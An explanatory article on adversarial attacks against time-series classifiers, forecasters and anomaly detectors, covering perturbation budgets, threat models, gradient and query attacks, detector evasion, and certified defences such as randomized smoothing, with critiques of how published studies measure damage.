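# Adversarial attacks on time-series models: perturbed values and injected features

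## What is changed, by how much, and how the damage is scored

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time, such as hourly temperatures, the closing prices of a share, or the voltage of a heartbeat. Machine-learning models classify time series, forecast how they will continue, or flag stretches that look wrong. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate change to its input that spoils the output, or steers it towards a result the attacker chose, while the input still passes for ordinary data. Researchers first found these attacks against image classifiers, in 2014. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) applied two of the image methods to time series and tested them on the 85 data sets of a public archive. They could find only one earlier paper on attacks against time-series classifiers.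 More papers have followed, but their results are hard to compare, largely because researchers measure both the change and the damage in different ways.

### Tasks, windows and horizons

A classifier takes a whole series and returns a probability for each of several labels. In one data set from the archive, each series contains 720 household electricity readings, taken every two minutes for 24 hours, and the label is the appliance (kettle, microwave or toaster). An attack succeeds if the model predicts the wrong appliance.

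A forecasting model uses a stretch of recent values, the input window, to predict a stretch of future values, the forecast horizon. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, set both to 96 steps, which they describe as standard in the field. On hourly data, each covers four days. When a new reading arrives, the window slides forward one step and the model forecasts again, so a single reading is an input to as many as 96 successive forecasts.

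An anomaly detector scores how unusual each segment of a time series is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. An attacker may want to keep the score of a real fault below the threshold, or to trigger false alarms until the operators ignore them. Some papers also use a detector to screen inputs to a classifier or forecaster, in which case the attacker must fool both models.

### Altered numbers and injected features

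The simplest attack, value perturbation, changes numbers that are already in the input. In the example below, a model reads eight hourly room temperatures, and the attacker has changed three of them by half a degree each.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured (°C) | 20.0 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 21.9 | 22.3 | 22.0 | 21.2 | 20.5 |
| Change | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
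| Model reads (°C) | 20.0 | 20.4 | 21.6 | 21.9 | 22.3 | 21.5 | 21.7 | 20.5 |

Feature injection adds something the source never produced: a pattern, a false record, or a fabricated or manipulated companion series. Suppose a model forecasts room temperature from room readings and an outdoor thermometer. The attacker leaves the room readings alone and adds a false three-hour warm spell to the outdoor series.

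| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, measured and read (°C) | 20.0 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 21.9 | 22.3 | 22.0 | 21.2 | 20.5 |
| Outdoors, measured (°C) | 12.0 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| Outdoors, model reads (°C) | 12.0 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 17.6 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 12.6 |

"Feature injection" has no settled usage. Engineers who work on sensors use the term false data injection. In *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things*, Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) write it as Z = X + F, where X is the list of true readings from one sensor, F is a list of false amounts of the same length, and Z is what the model receives. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) describes an indirect attack, in which the attacker cannot alter the series whose forecast is the target but changes a few of the other series, each value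 by no more than a fixed threshold. The outdoor thermometer above is an example. In research on poisoned training data, a trigger is a pattern that the attacker adds to the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever the pattern appears in its input. *BACKTIME* (2024) applies this idea to forecasting.

The two operations overlap more than their names suggest. Subtracting the true outdoor readings from the false ones gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0, which is a value perturbation of the outdoor series. The same follows from the formula of Mode and colleagues. An injected pattern is usually distinguished by its shape and size. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of a surgical research robot, defines three such shapes for a false joint angle. A step adds a fixed offset from some moment onwards. A ramp adds a little more in every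 frame, so 0.1 degrees per frame comes to 2 degrees after 20 frames. Noise adds a new random offset each time, with an average of zero. A false record is the one case that does not reduce so neatly to addition. If the attacker inserts an extra reading after hour 3, every later reading moves along by one place, and a limit on the change to each value no longer describes what happened.

### The threat model

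A threat model states what the attacker wants, what they know, and what they can access and when. Without one, a finding that a model is vulnerable means little, because almost any model fails against an attacker who can write the whole input. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published in March 2025 by the US standards institute NIST, gives a general scheme that sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life they target and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division for time-series foundation models, large models that learn from many kinds of series and then forecast new ones without further training.

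An untargeted attack only has to make the output wrong. A targeted attack has to produce a particular output, and for a forecast this calls for a whole target curve. Zhang and colleagues build theirs from the model's own clean forecast x̂ by the rule

y(τ) = a · x̂(τ) + c(τ)

where τ counts the steps of the horizon. A positive a with c = 0 scales the forecast up or down, and a negative a turns it upside down. Setting a = 1 and c(τ) = bτ adds a drift: with b = 0.5, a forecast of 20, 21, 22 becomes 20.5, 22, 23.5. A c that differs from zero at a few steps only shifts those steps and leaves the others alone.

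Real attackers tend to want errors in a particular direction. Mode and colleagues study a system that estimates how long an aircraft engine can run before it needs repair. Their attacker wants to delay maintenance, so the estimate must come out too long. An estimate that is too short by the same amount leads to an early inspection, which doesn't help the attacker, but an ordinary error score is the same in both cases.

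A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute directly how the output responds to each input value. "Black-box" covers at least two situations. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker sends inputs to the model and observes the forecasts, up to 500 times per attack for one of the methods. In the study by Su and colleagues, the attacker computes the perturbation on a stand-in (surrogate) model and hopes that it transfers to the real one. An attacker who can query a system hundreds of times per forecast without being noticed is in a much better position than one who gets a single try.

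Assumptions vary most about the attacker's access. Mode and colleagues give their attacker access to 3 of an engine's 21 sensors and assume that the attacker knows each sensor's permitted range from the manufacturer's data sheet. The point of entry also limits the shape of the false signal. In the robot study, an attacker who rewrites the reported joint angle can make it jump within one frame, but one who can only send false commands has to wait for the arm to move. Single joints take 9 to 26 milliseconds, or one to four of the detector's frames, to reach 90% of their final position, so a sudden command appears in the data as a short ramp.

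Attacks also differ in timing. A backdoor attacker acts during training, and the trigger takes effect later. Most other attackers alter the input of a trained model at test time. The attacker in *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) works on a live stream, sees a short buffer of recent readings and makes a decision at each new step. Mode and colleagues distinguish a continuous injection, which runs from its start to the last reading, from an interim one, which stops earlier.

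In live data, a reading's value is fixed once it has been recorded, a constraint that older methods ignored. Su and colleagues point out that the usual methods compute a separate perturbation for each window, so the same 3 p.m. reading may get +0.4 in one window and −0.4 in the next. With a window of 96 steps, one reading can have 96 conflicting values, but the record can hold only one. Su and colleagues require a single change per time stamp, shared by every window that contains it. Attack results obtained without this requirement may still describe the model correctly, but an attacker could hardly carry out such an attack on a stored series.

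### The budget: how far and how often

Two separate quantities limit the change. The amplitude bound ε is the most that any single value may move. The perturbation rate r is the share of time steps that the attacker may touch. Zhang and colleagues join them in one constraint on the perturbation δ, a list of L changes, one for each step of the window:

‖δ‖₀ ≤ rL and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in δ, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry. At r = 25%, an attacker may alter 24 readings in a 96-step window, and the other 72 reach the model as measured. If ε is 0.5 °C, each of the 24 may rise or fall by at most that amount.

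A single limit on the total size of the changes does not control how they are spread across readings. The common Euclidean measure of total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A Euclidean limit of 4.9 degrees allows a change of half a degree in all 96 readings, but it also allows a change of 4.9 degrees in only one reading, and these two attacks have different chances of being detected.

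The pair (r, ε) does not specify which steps the attacker alters. Zhang and colleagues alter the last rL steps of the window by default, because they found forecasts most sensitive there. With hourly data and a 96-step window, r = 25% covers the entire last day. Scattering the same number of altered steps over all four days would be a different attack with the same r and ε.

When the data has several channels, a paper must also state whether the rate is a share of time steps or of values. An attacker who falsifies 3 of 21 sensors at every step changes 100% of the time steps but 14% of the values. In backdoor studies, the injection rate is instead the share of the training data that carries the trigger.

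The figure that causes the most confusion is "10%", which may refer to at least five things. Suppose a 96-hour temperature window has a standard deviation of 2 °C, a difference of 10 °C between its lowest and highest readings, and one reading of 20 °C.

| "10%", or ε = 0.1, as a share of | Largest change to this reading | Readings open to change |
|---|---|---|
| the value itself | 2.0 °C | 96 |
| the range | 1.0 °C | 96 |
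| the variance (4 °C²) | 0.4 | 96 |
| the standard deviation | 0.2 °C | 96 |
| the time steps | set separately by ε | 9 |

The largest amplitude is ten times the smallest, but the amplitudes are measured in different units. Su and colleagues limit each change to 10% of the value. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues first rescale their data to run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.10 is a tenth of the range observed in the initial buffer. They also mention attacks in fewer than 10% of time steps in their abstract, but that figure is a rate, not an amplitude. In data rescaled to a standard deviation of one, an ε of 0.1 is a tenth of the standard deviation.

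Another defect of a bound set as a percentage of the value is that it depends on the unit. Under a 10% bound, a reading of 20 °C may move by 2 °C, but the same temperature written as 68 °F may move by 6.8 °F, or about 3.8 °C. At the freezing point, the bound allows no change in Celsius but a change of 3.2 °F in Fahrenheit. This happens because both scales have an arbitrary zero. The problem does not arise for quantities with a true zero, such as electricity consumption, where switching from kilowatts to watts multiplies the value and the bound by the same factor. It returns if the bound is applied to standardised data, because 10% of the value then means 10% of the distance from the mean.

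The variance row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who multiply ε by the variance of the input window. Variance is in squared units, so the rule as printed also gives a different budget when the unit changes. With ε = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the variance is 4 and the budget is 0.4 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same window has a standard deviation of 3.6 and a variance of 12.96, so the budget is about 1.3 °F, or 0.72 °C. The problem disappears when the window's standard deviation is one, because the variance is then also one. Otherwise, the budget is disproportionately large for volatile series and small for quiet ones.

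ε is easier to understand when translated into a change in the original feature values. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) does this for network intrusion detectors, which work on summary records of traffic rather than time series, though the point carries over. Its bound applies to standardised logarithms, which are hard to interpret directly. An ε of 0.05 multiplies a typical modifiable feature by about 1.18, and an ε of 0.2 roughly doubles it, which an attacker who controls packet sizes and send rates could plausibly manage. The study uses its largest budget, 0.5, as a stress test and excludes it from the robustness score used for its main comparison.

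### Scoring the damage

Attacks on classifiers are usually scored by attack success rate. If a model labels 90 of 100 series correctly before the attack and 45 after it, the success rate is 50%, because the attack made 45 of the 90 correct answers wrong. Dividing by all 100 series gives 45% instead, and counting every wrong answer after the attack gives 55%, which includes the 10 series the model had already mislabeled. For a targeted attack, only answers that match the attacker's chosen label count as successes.

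Forecasts have no such natural line between right and wrong, since every forecast is off by something. Su and colleagues supply a line in their formal definition: an attack succeeds if the clean error is at most ξ and the error after the attack exceeds γ, where ξ is the limit of an acceptable forecast and γ the point at which it becomes unacceptable. A grid operator might choose thresholds with some confidence. A researcher with a benchmark mostly cannot, and the success rate would move with the choice. In their experiments they report a percentage increase in error instead:

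increase = (error under attack − clean error) / clean error × 100%

The reported damage depends a good deal on the error measure. If an attack doubles every individual error, the mean absolute error rises by 100% and the mean squared error by 300%.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar measure, the relative error deviation (RED). For an untargeted attack, RED is the same ratio without the factor of 100, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. A RED of 1 means that the error doubled. The errors must be measured against the true continuation of the series, because measuring them against the model's own clean forecast would make the clean error zero and the ratio enormous. For a targeted attack, the error is the distance to the attacker's target curve and the sign is reversed, so RED is the share of that distance that the attack closed. It reaches its maximum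 of 1 when the forecast matches the target exactly, and it is negative when the forecast moves away from the target. Untargeted and targeted RED values are therefore not directly comparable.

Relative scores make accurate models look less robust. If an attack raises one model's error from 0.2 to 0.4 and another's from 1.0 to 1.2, it adds 0.2 to both, but the relative increases are 100% and 20%. The first model's error is still a third of the second's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and add robustness curves, which plot absolute error against the attack budget ε. The curves show each model's error without an attack, how fast it rises, and whether the ranking of two models reverses at some ε. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had already plotted accuracy against ε for classifiers.

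The measured damage also depends on which steps the average covers. Suppose an attacker strikes at 10% of the steps and triples the absolute error there, from 1 to 3. The mean error rises by 200% over the attacked steps, but by 20% over the whole series, from 1.0 to 1.2. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues count only the attacked steps, which is defensible because they want to measure the effect of each strike. But their attack strikes when the model's prediction interval is unusually wide, and even an undisturbed forecast probably errs more than usual at those steps. Their tables don't give the clean error for the same steps. Their headline figure, an error up to 2.42 times as high, compares their attack with another attack, so it doesn't directly measure the increase over the clean error.

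The remaining score measures detectability. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues run a detector of adversarial inputs over the stream and report its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm). A low F1 is good for the attacker. But F1 also falls when attacks become rarer, even if the detector works exactly as before. If a detector catches 80% of attacked steps and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, its F1 is 0.84 when half of all steps are under attack but 0.59 when a tenth are, because false alarms then outnumber true ones. F1 scores can therefore be compared fairly only at equal attack rates, and the *INTARG* experiments hold the rates roughly equal.

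### What a sound test needs

Papers seem to skip the requirement of a random-noise baseline most often. The noise must alter the same number of steps as the attack and move each by exactly ε, with the sign chosen at random. Suppose the clean error is 1.0, random noise raises it to 1.3 and the attack raises it to 1.5. Then more than half of the damage could come from any disturbance of that size, such as a faulty sensor. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report such a baseline. Their figures show that the models perform worse under attack, but not how much of the decline is due to the attacker's calculation.

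Testing at a single budget is of little use for comparing two models, since their ranking may reverse at another. Zhang and colleagues combine four amplitude bounds with four rates, and their main results average RED over all sixteen combinations. The average needs to be reported with the curves, because it cannot distinguish a model that degrades gradually from one that stays accurate at first and then fails abruptly.

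More than one attack method is necessary because a low damage score can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack failed. On weather data, one foundation model in the study by Zhang and colleagues has a RED of 0.04 under a white-box attack that follows the model's gradients, and 0.41 under a black-box attack that only tries changes and keeps those that work. The white-box attacker has strictly more information and should never do worse. The low figure therefore reflects an attack that got stuck, probably because the model's internal switching between sub-networks disturbs the gradients. To check for such failures, the intrusion-detection study runs its random search for extra passes to see whether the result still changes. For models made of decision trees, whose output changes only at certain thresholds, it adds a search that tries values just on either side of each threshold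 within reach.

The altered series should also pass a plausibility check. *Fre-CW* (2025), a paper on targeted attacks against forecasts, notes that larger perturbations are easier to detect, which is the basic reason to limit their size. But a small ε does not guarantee plausibility. Mode and colleagues check whether each falsified reading lies between the sensor's minimum and maximum. This check is weak because a temperature that jumps from the bottom of the range to the top in one step would pass. Better checks use what is known about the source, such as how fast a robot arm can move, or run a detector and report what it caught.

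Tests of a defence should include attacks designed to get past it. A smoothing filter will remove the jagged perturbation of an attacker who doesn't know about it, but an attacker who does can account for the filter when computing the perturbation and find slow changes that pass through. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues noted in 2019 that most detectors of adversarial inputs are vulnerable to attacks designed to fool them. The perturbations in the *INTARG* experiments target only the forecaster, so the F1 scores probably overstate how well the detector would perform against an attacker who optimised against both models.

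## What the mathematics predicts

The simplest forecaster multiplies each reading in its input window by a fixed weight and adds the results. The most damaging attack on such a model takes a few lines to work out by hand, and most attacks on larger models start from the same calculation.

### The worst change to a linear forecaster

Write the forecast as

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the readings and the w's their weights. If the attacker adds δᵢ to reading i, the forecast moves by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. No term depends on another, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. When no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the best choice is to raise a reading by ε if its weight is positive and lower it by ε if its weight is negative. The forecast then rises by

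ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

and reversing every sign lowers it by the same amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this result for linear classifiers.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and ε is 2 °C.

| Readings changed | Perturbation rate | Shift in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | 2.0 °C |
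| The two heaviest | 40% | 1.6 °C |
| The heaviest | 20% | 1.0 °C |
| One of the lightest | 20% | 0.1 °C |

Damage therefore need not be proportional to the perturbation rate. Perturbing a fifth of the readings can cause half of the possible damage or only a twentieth, depending on which readings the attacker picks. If a model puts most of its weight on the newest readings, perturbing those does the most damage. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that forecasts are most sensitive to the end of the window.

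If the weights are positive and sum to one, the forecast is a weighted average of the readings and cannot move by more than ε. Negative weights allow larger changes. For example, a forecaster that assumes the latest rise will continue doubles the newest reading and subtracts the one before. Its weights, 2 and −1, also sum to one, but their absolute values sum to three. If an attacker raises the newest reading by ε = 0.5 °C and lowers the previous one by the same amount, the forecast rises by 1.5 °C.

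The attacker cannot repeat this every hour, because an hour later the raised reading is the second newest and would have to be lowered. Su and colleagues allow only one change per time stamp. Under that rule, the best way to keep every forecast too high is to raise all readings by 0.5 °C, which lifts each forecast by only 0.5 °C. Analyzing windows separately therefore overstates the sustained shift threefold. An attacker who doesn't care about direction can still produce an error of 1.5 °C every hour by alternating changes of +0.5 and −0.5 °C, which makes the forecasts alternately too high and too low.

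Goodfellow and colleagues point out that many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a linear model's output. If each of n inputs changes by ε and the weights have average size m, the output can shift by εmn. This matters for images with thousands of pixels. A longer window does not necessarily make a forecaster more vulnerable, however. If the forecast is the average of the values in the window, each weight is 1/n, so mn stays at one as the window grows and the shift is no larger than ε.

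### Crafted changes and random noise

When a forecast weights n readings equally, at 1/n each, the crafted attack raises every reading by ε and shifts the forecast by ε. If each reading instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) shift is ε/√n. For a window of 96 readings, that is about a tenth of ε.

The gap is much smaller when a few readings have most of the weight. For the five weights above, random signs typically shift the forecast by 1.2 °C, against 2.0 °C for the crafted attack, so a noise baseline would account for more than half of the damage. Other kinds of noise can do more damage than random signs. For an averaging forecaster, a thermometer that reads ε too high all day does exactly as much damage as the optimal attack.

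### Gradient attacks on nonlinear models

A neural network has no fixed weights on its inputs, but near any given input it behaves roughly like a linear model. The slopes of its output take the place of the weights. Training software computes similar slopes by a procedure called backpropagation in order to adjust the model's parameters. An attacker with white-box access uses the same procedure to find how the loss, a measure of the model's error, responds to each reading. The list of these slopes is the gradient, written ∇L. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes it once and moves every reading by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss:

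δ = ε · sign(∇L)

This is exactly the worst change for logistic regression, which is linear except for a final squashing of the output. It raised the error rate for telling a handwritten 3 from a 7 from 1.6% to 99%, with ε equal to a quarter of the pixel range. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes a variant for Euclidean limits that divides the gradient by its length, so steeper slopes get larger changes.

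According to Su and colleagues, early attacks on forecasters adapted attacks on image classifiers by replacing the image with a time series and the classification loss with the squared error. The gradient of the squared error contains the factor ŷ − y, the forecast minus the true value, so the attack pushes the forecast further in the direction of its existing error. On a live stream, nobody knows y yet. One workaround they describe is a separate classifier that predicts, for each window, whether to push the forecast up or down. Using the model's own clean forecast in place of y does not work with FGSM, because the error and its gradient start at zero and the method changes nothing.

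FGSM also assumes that the slopes stay the same over the distance ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on image classifiers built from many linear pieces and found that the line from a clean image to its FGSM version crosses many of these pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction does. The linear derivation is therefore useful only as a first approximation for deep networks.

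The iterated form takes shorter steps and checks the slopes again after each:

1. Start with no change, δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient at the altered input x + δ.
3. Move each entry of δ by a small step α in the direction of its slope's sign.
4. Cut any entry that has passed ε or −ε back to that limit, and return to step 2.

Suppose the attacker may change a single reading by up to 1 °C, and the loss rises to a peak at +0.6 and then falls. FGSM jumps to +1 and overshoots the peak. The iterated form with α = 0.1 stays near the peak, but if there is a higher one at −0.9, it misses it because its first step is in the positive direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the limits, and an attacker who runs it from several starting points and keeps the result with the highest loss will probably find the higher peak.

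The momentum variant steps in the direction of a running total of gradients. Each round, it multiplies the old total by a decay factor μ and adds the new gradient, scaled so that its absolute values sum to one. Suppose μ = 1 and the scaled gradients for one reading are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2 in three successive rounds. The totals are +0.3, +0.2 and +0.4, so the reading keeps rising in the second round, when the plain iterated form would lower it. Su and colleagues say this steadier path helps the attack transfer to other models. Their rule allows only one change per time stamp, so they combine the gradients from all the windows that contain a reading before they change it.

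Crafted and random changes also have different effects when used in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image classifier on FGSM examples, its error rate on new FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained a similar network with a random ±ε added to each pixel, the error rate was still 86.2%.

### Attacks by query

An attacker who cannot compute the gradient can estimate it by sending inputs to the model. For a linear forecaster, the attacker sends the clean window once, then raises one reading at a time by one degree and records how much the forecast changes. If raising the first reading raises the forecast by 0.5, that reading's weight is 0.5. For a window of n readings, the attacker knows every weight after n + 1 queries and can compute the same attack as someone with full access to the model.

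The usual way to estimate the gradient of a nonlinear model is to send two queries per reading, one with the reading slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered, and divide the difference in loss by the difference between the two values. A 96-step window takes 192 queries for one gradient, so the limit of 500 queries in the study by Zhang and colleagues would allow two. Another method uses fewer queries by nudging all the readings at once in a random pattern of ups and downs, then repeating the query with the pattern reversed. The difference in loss gives the slope along that pattern, and averaging over many patterns gives a rough gradient. Both methods fail if the system rounds its output so coarsely that small nudges don't change it.

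Random search doesn't need gradients. The attacker proposes a change within the limits, queries the model, keeps the change if it increases the damage, and repeats. This works on models whose output changes in jumps, such as decision trees, and can handle almost any extra constraint, but it takes many queries. Bayesian optimisation, another gradient-free method that Su and colleagues mention, reduces the number by fitting a statistical model to earlier results and using it to choose the next query.

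### State-space forecasters

A state-space model condenses the past into a short list of numbers, the state, which it updates with each new reading. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) analyse Spacetime, a state-space model in which an encoder processes the input window and a decoder generates the forecast. They assume that each part has one layer and that the neural-network blocks pass their input on unchanged. The model is then linear, and its forecast is Hu, where u is the window of ℓ readings and H is a table of weights with one row for each of the h forecast steps.

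If the whole change has a Euclidean size of at most 1, the largest possible shift in the forecast is exactly σ_max(H), the largest singular value of H. This is the largest factor by which H can stretch any input. For a single-step forecast, it equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or 0.60 for the five weights above.

The exact value does not reveal which part of the network is responsible, so Anand and Pappas also derive bounds:

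‖H‖₁ / √h ≤ σ_max(H) ≤ √ℓ · ‖H‖₁

Here ‖H‖₁ is the total influence of the most influential reading on the forecast. The bounds are very loose. With the 84 hours of input and 12 hours of output used in the electricity experiment, the upper bound is 32 times the lower. The bounds are mainly useful because the formula for H contains repeated products of the model's internal matrices. If the state grows by 5% per step, a disturbance is multiplied by 57 after 83 steps, and if it shrinks by 5%, only 1.4% of the disturbance is left. An unstable encoder or decoder should therefore make long input windows dangerous, and instability in the loop that feeds the decoder's predictions back into it should make long forecast horizons dangerous.

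The experiments, run on a noisy sine wave, support the theory only weakly. The error under attack rose with the length of the window, but the encoder in those runs was stable (its state shrank by 7% to 13% per step), so they do not test what an unstable encoder does. The error also rose with the horizon, though the feedback loop's growth factor in those runs was between 0.998 and 1.003, and even the highest value compounds to only about 1.3 over a hundred steps. A third bound grows with the square root of the size of the decoder's state. It would allow a 73% increase from size 2 to size 6, but the measured error rose only from 4.04 to 4.11.

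To train a more robust model, Anand and Pappas drop the limit on attack size and allow any attack that doesn't trigger an alarm. On electricity data, attacks that stayed below a neural-network detector's threshold raised the mean absolute error from about 46 to 225. A simpler detector based on the forecast error held it to 108 and had fewer false alarms. Anand and Pappas favour the neural-network detector because the error per unit of attack size was lower, but a grid operator would surely care more about the total error.

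A detector can also miss changes that exceed any size limit. In some linear encoders, certain inputs that grow at every step cancel out in the encoder's output, so an alarm based on that output does not trigger while the internal state grows. One encoder in the sine-wave experiment had this flaw, with a growth factor of 1.39 per step. Such an input grows by a factor of 27 over ten steps, so a range check on the raw readings should catch it.

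The paper's last attack is model-free, meaning that the attacker needs no access to the forecaster. The attacker assumes that the model is accurate and that scaling its input scales its forecast. Suppose the true continuation has a Euclidean length of 1,000 and the alarm sounds when the forecast is more than 400 away from it. Multiplying every reading by slightly less than 1.4 then puts the forecast just under 400 away, so the alarm stays silent. But a real attacker can't know the true continuation in advance and would need a good forecast of their own. Anand and Pappas report that such attacks cause at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size, which is a weak baseline. On data on daily US births, PGD raised the error only from 379.1 to 379.5, while the model-free attack raised it to 922.4.

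### Attacks on a decision

In *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021), the attacker tries to change the decision that someone bases on a forecast. The defender's Bayesian model gives a probability for each possible future value, and the defender chooses the action with the highest expected benefit. In one example, an advertiser pays 100 to place an advertisement and earns 0.95 per visitor, so it is worth placing only if the forecast exceeds about 105 visitors. The clean forecast is about 80, so the attacker has to raise it past that threshold to make the advertiser pay for an advertisement that isn't worth placing. The attacker does this by adding fake visits over the last 20 time steps before the decision.

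The defender also runs a monitor. For each new reading, it divides the reading's probability under the current model by its probability under an alternative model. Call this ratio H (no relation to the matrix above). The monitor then updates a running score V:

new V = H · min(1, old V)

An alarm sounds when V falls below a threshold. One reading with H = 0.8 is unremarkable, but ten in a row bring V down to 0.11. This monitor is therefore good at catching a constant offset, which is the optimal attack on an averaging forecaster.

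Naveiro therefore searches for the change that keeps the lowest value of V as high as possible while still producing the wrong decision. The search uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often over time. In the second example, a supermarket should stock 136 units for the weekend, and the attacker wants it to stock no more than 116. The search found a gradual decline in sales over the three previous weekends, which barely affected the monitor. When Naveiro instead minimised the Euclidean size of the change, the supermarket again ordered 116 units, but V fell far enough to trigger the alarm.

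These two worked examples show that such attacks exist, but not how often they would succeed. They also assume a very powerful attacker, an insider who knows the defender's model and goals and the true readings for the whole period of the attack. Naveiro acknowledges that an attacker who must decide one step at a time would be more realistic.

### Limits on summary statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, also reject the limit on individual values, but for a different reason. In a data set on chlorine concentration, some series with different labels are within a Euclidean distance of 0.3 of each other, which is about the average size of an FGSM change at ε = 0.3. A change of that size could turn a series into one that belongs to the other class, so the new label would be correct. Their framework,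 TSA-STAT, instead limits how far the attack may move summary statistics such as the mean, standard deviation and skewness of each channel.

The attack itself is a polynomial in the readings, for example

x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²

with separate coefficients for each time step and channel. A gradient method adjusts the coefficients to reduce the sum of two losses, one for missing the target label and one for moving the statistics. Belkhouja and Doppa prove that polynomials can produce altered series that adding a fixed δ cannot. For a single series this makes no difference, since any altered version equals the original plus some δ. The advantage is in universal attacks, where one set of coefficients has to work on many series. Setting a₁ to 1.1 adds 2 to a reading of 20 and 1 to a reading of 10, whereas a fixed δ adds the same to both. Without any queries, attacks computed on one network made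 a different type of network return the attacker's label for 89% of series in a set of synthetic shapes, but for only 5.7% in a set of pen movements.

The limits are weaker than they look because the mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and root mean square all ignore the order of the readings. A heartbeat played backwards has the same values for all five. Autocorrelation, which measures how readings relate to earlier ones, was the only candidate statistic that depended on order. Belkhouja and Doppa's selection procedure discarded it, along with other statistics that the optimiser could not keep close to their original values.

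### Certificates and randomized smoothing

An attack gives a lower bound on the possible damage. A robustness certificate gives an upper bound by proving that no change within a stated limit can do more than a stated amount of damage. For the linear forecaster, these bounds are equal, because the best attack does ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) damage and no other attack within ε can do more. For most neural networks, finding the exact worst case takes too much computation, so practical certificates tend to overestimate it.

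Randomized smoothing produces a certificate for any classifier. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that this label cannot change as long as the Euclidean size of the attacker's change is below

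R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the probability of the winning label under noise, p_B that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The proof works because a small change moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, and the shares of the labels cannot differ by more than the part that doesn't overlap. With σ = 0.5 °C, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64 °C. A change of 0.3 °C could reduce the winner's share to 75% at worst, which still leaves it the winner. In practice, the defender estimates the probabilities from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. It covers the smoothed classifier and not the original one, and it applies to wrong labels as much as to right ones.

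R limits the total change, so over a 96-step window it allows only 0.065 °C per reading if the attacker changes all of them. To cover half a degree on every reading, R would have to be 4.9 °C, which at the same probabilities requires noise with a standard deviation of 3.8 °C. If the series varies by only 2 °C, that much noise would probably hide the signal, and p_A would fall below 0.9. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found this trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

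*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* extends smoothing to forecasters by averaging over noisy inputs, and also tests it as a defence. For d series and noise level σ, its theorem limits how much an attack can change the probability that the forecast falls below any given values. The limit is √d/σ times the Euclidean size of the attack. With ten series and σ = 0.5, it reaches 1 at an attack size of about 0.16. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about larger attacks.

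TSA-STAT also has a certificate, but it needs more caution. Belkhouja and Doppa state that the label stays the same for every altered series whose mean is within a computed distance of the original mean. This cannot be right in general, because if every series in a data set had a mean of zero, as in standardised data, they would all get the same label. Their proof covers only the most frequent label under added Gaussian noise when the mean of that noise shifts. It also uses the noise covariance where the standard formula uses the inverse, which makes the certified distance ten times too large for a single value with a noise variance of 0.1. They report a certified distance of at least 1 for 28% of an activity data set, but because of these problems the result does not guarantee that those series are safe from attack.

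Even a correct certificate depends on a chosen bound. The proof for R = 0.64 °C holds against every attacker who stays within that bound, but it gives no guarantee against one who can write 40 °C into the record. The kind of attacker a system faces depends on who can alter its sensors, data feeds and stored readings, and when. The proof is based on an assumption about that access, which can be checked only by examining the actual system.

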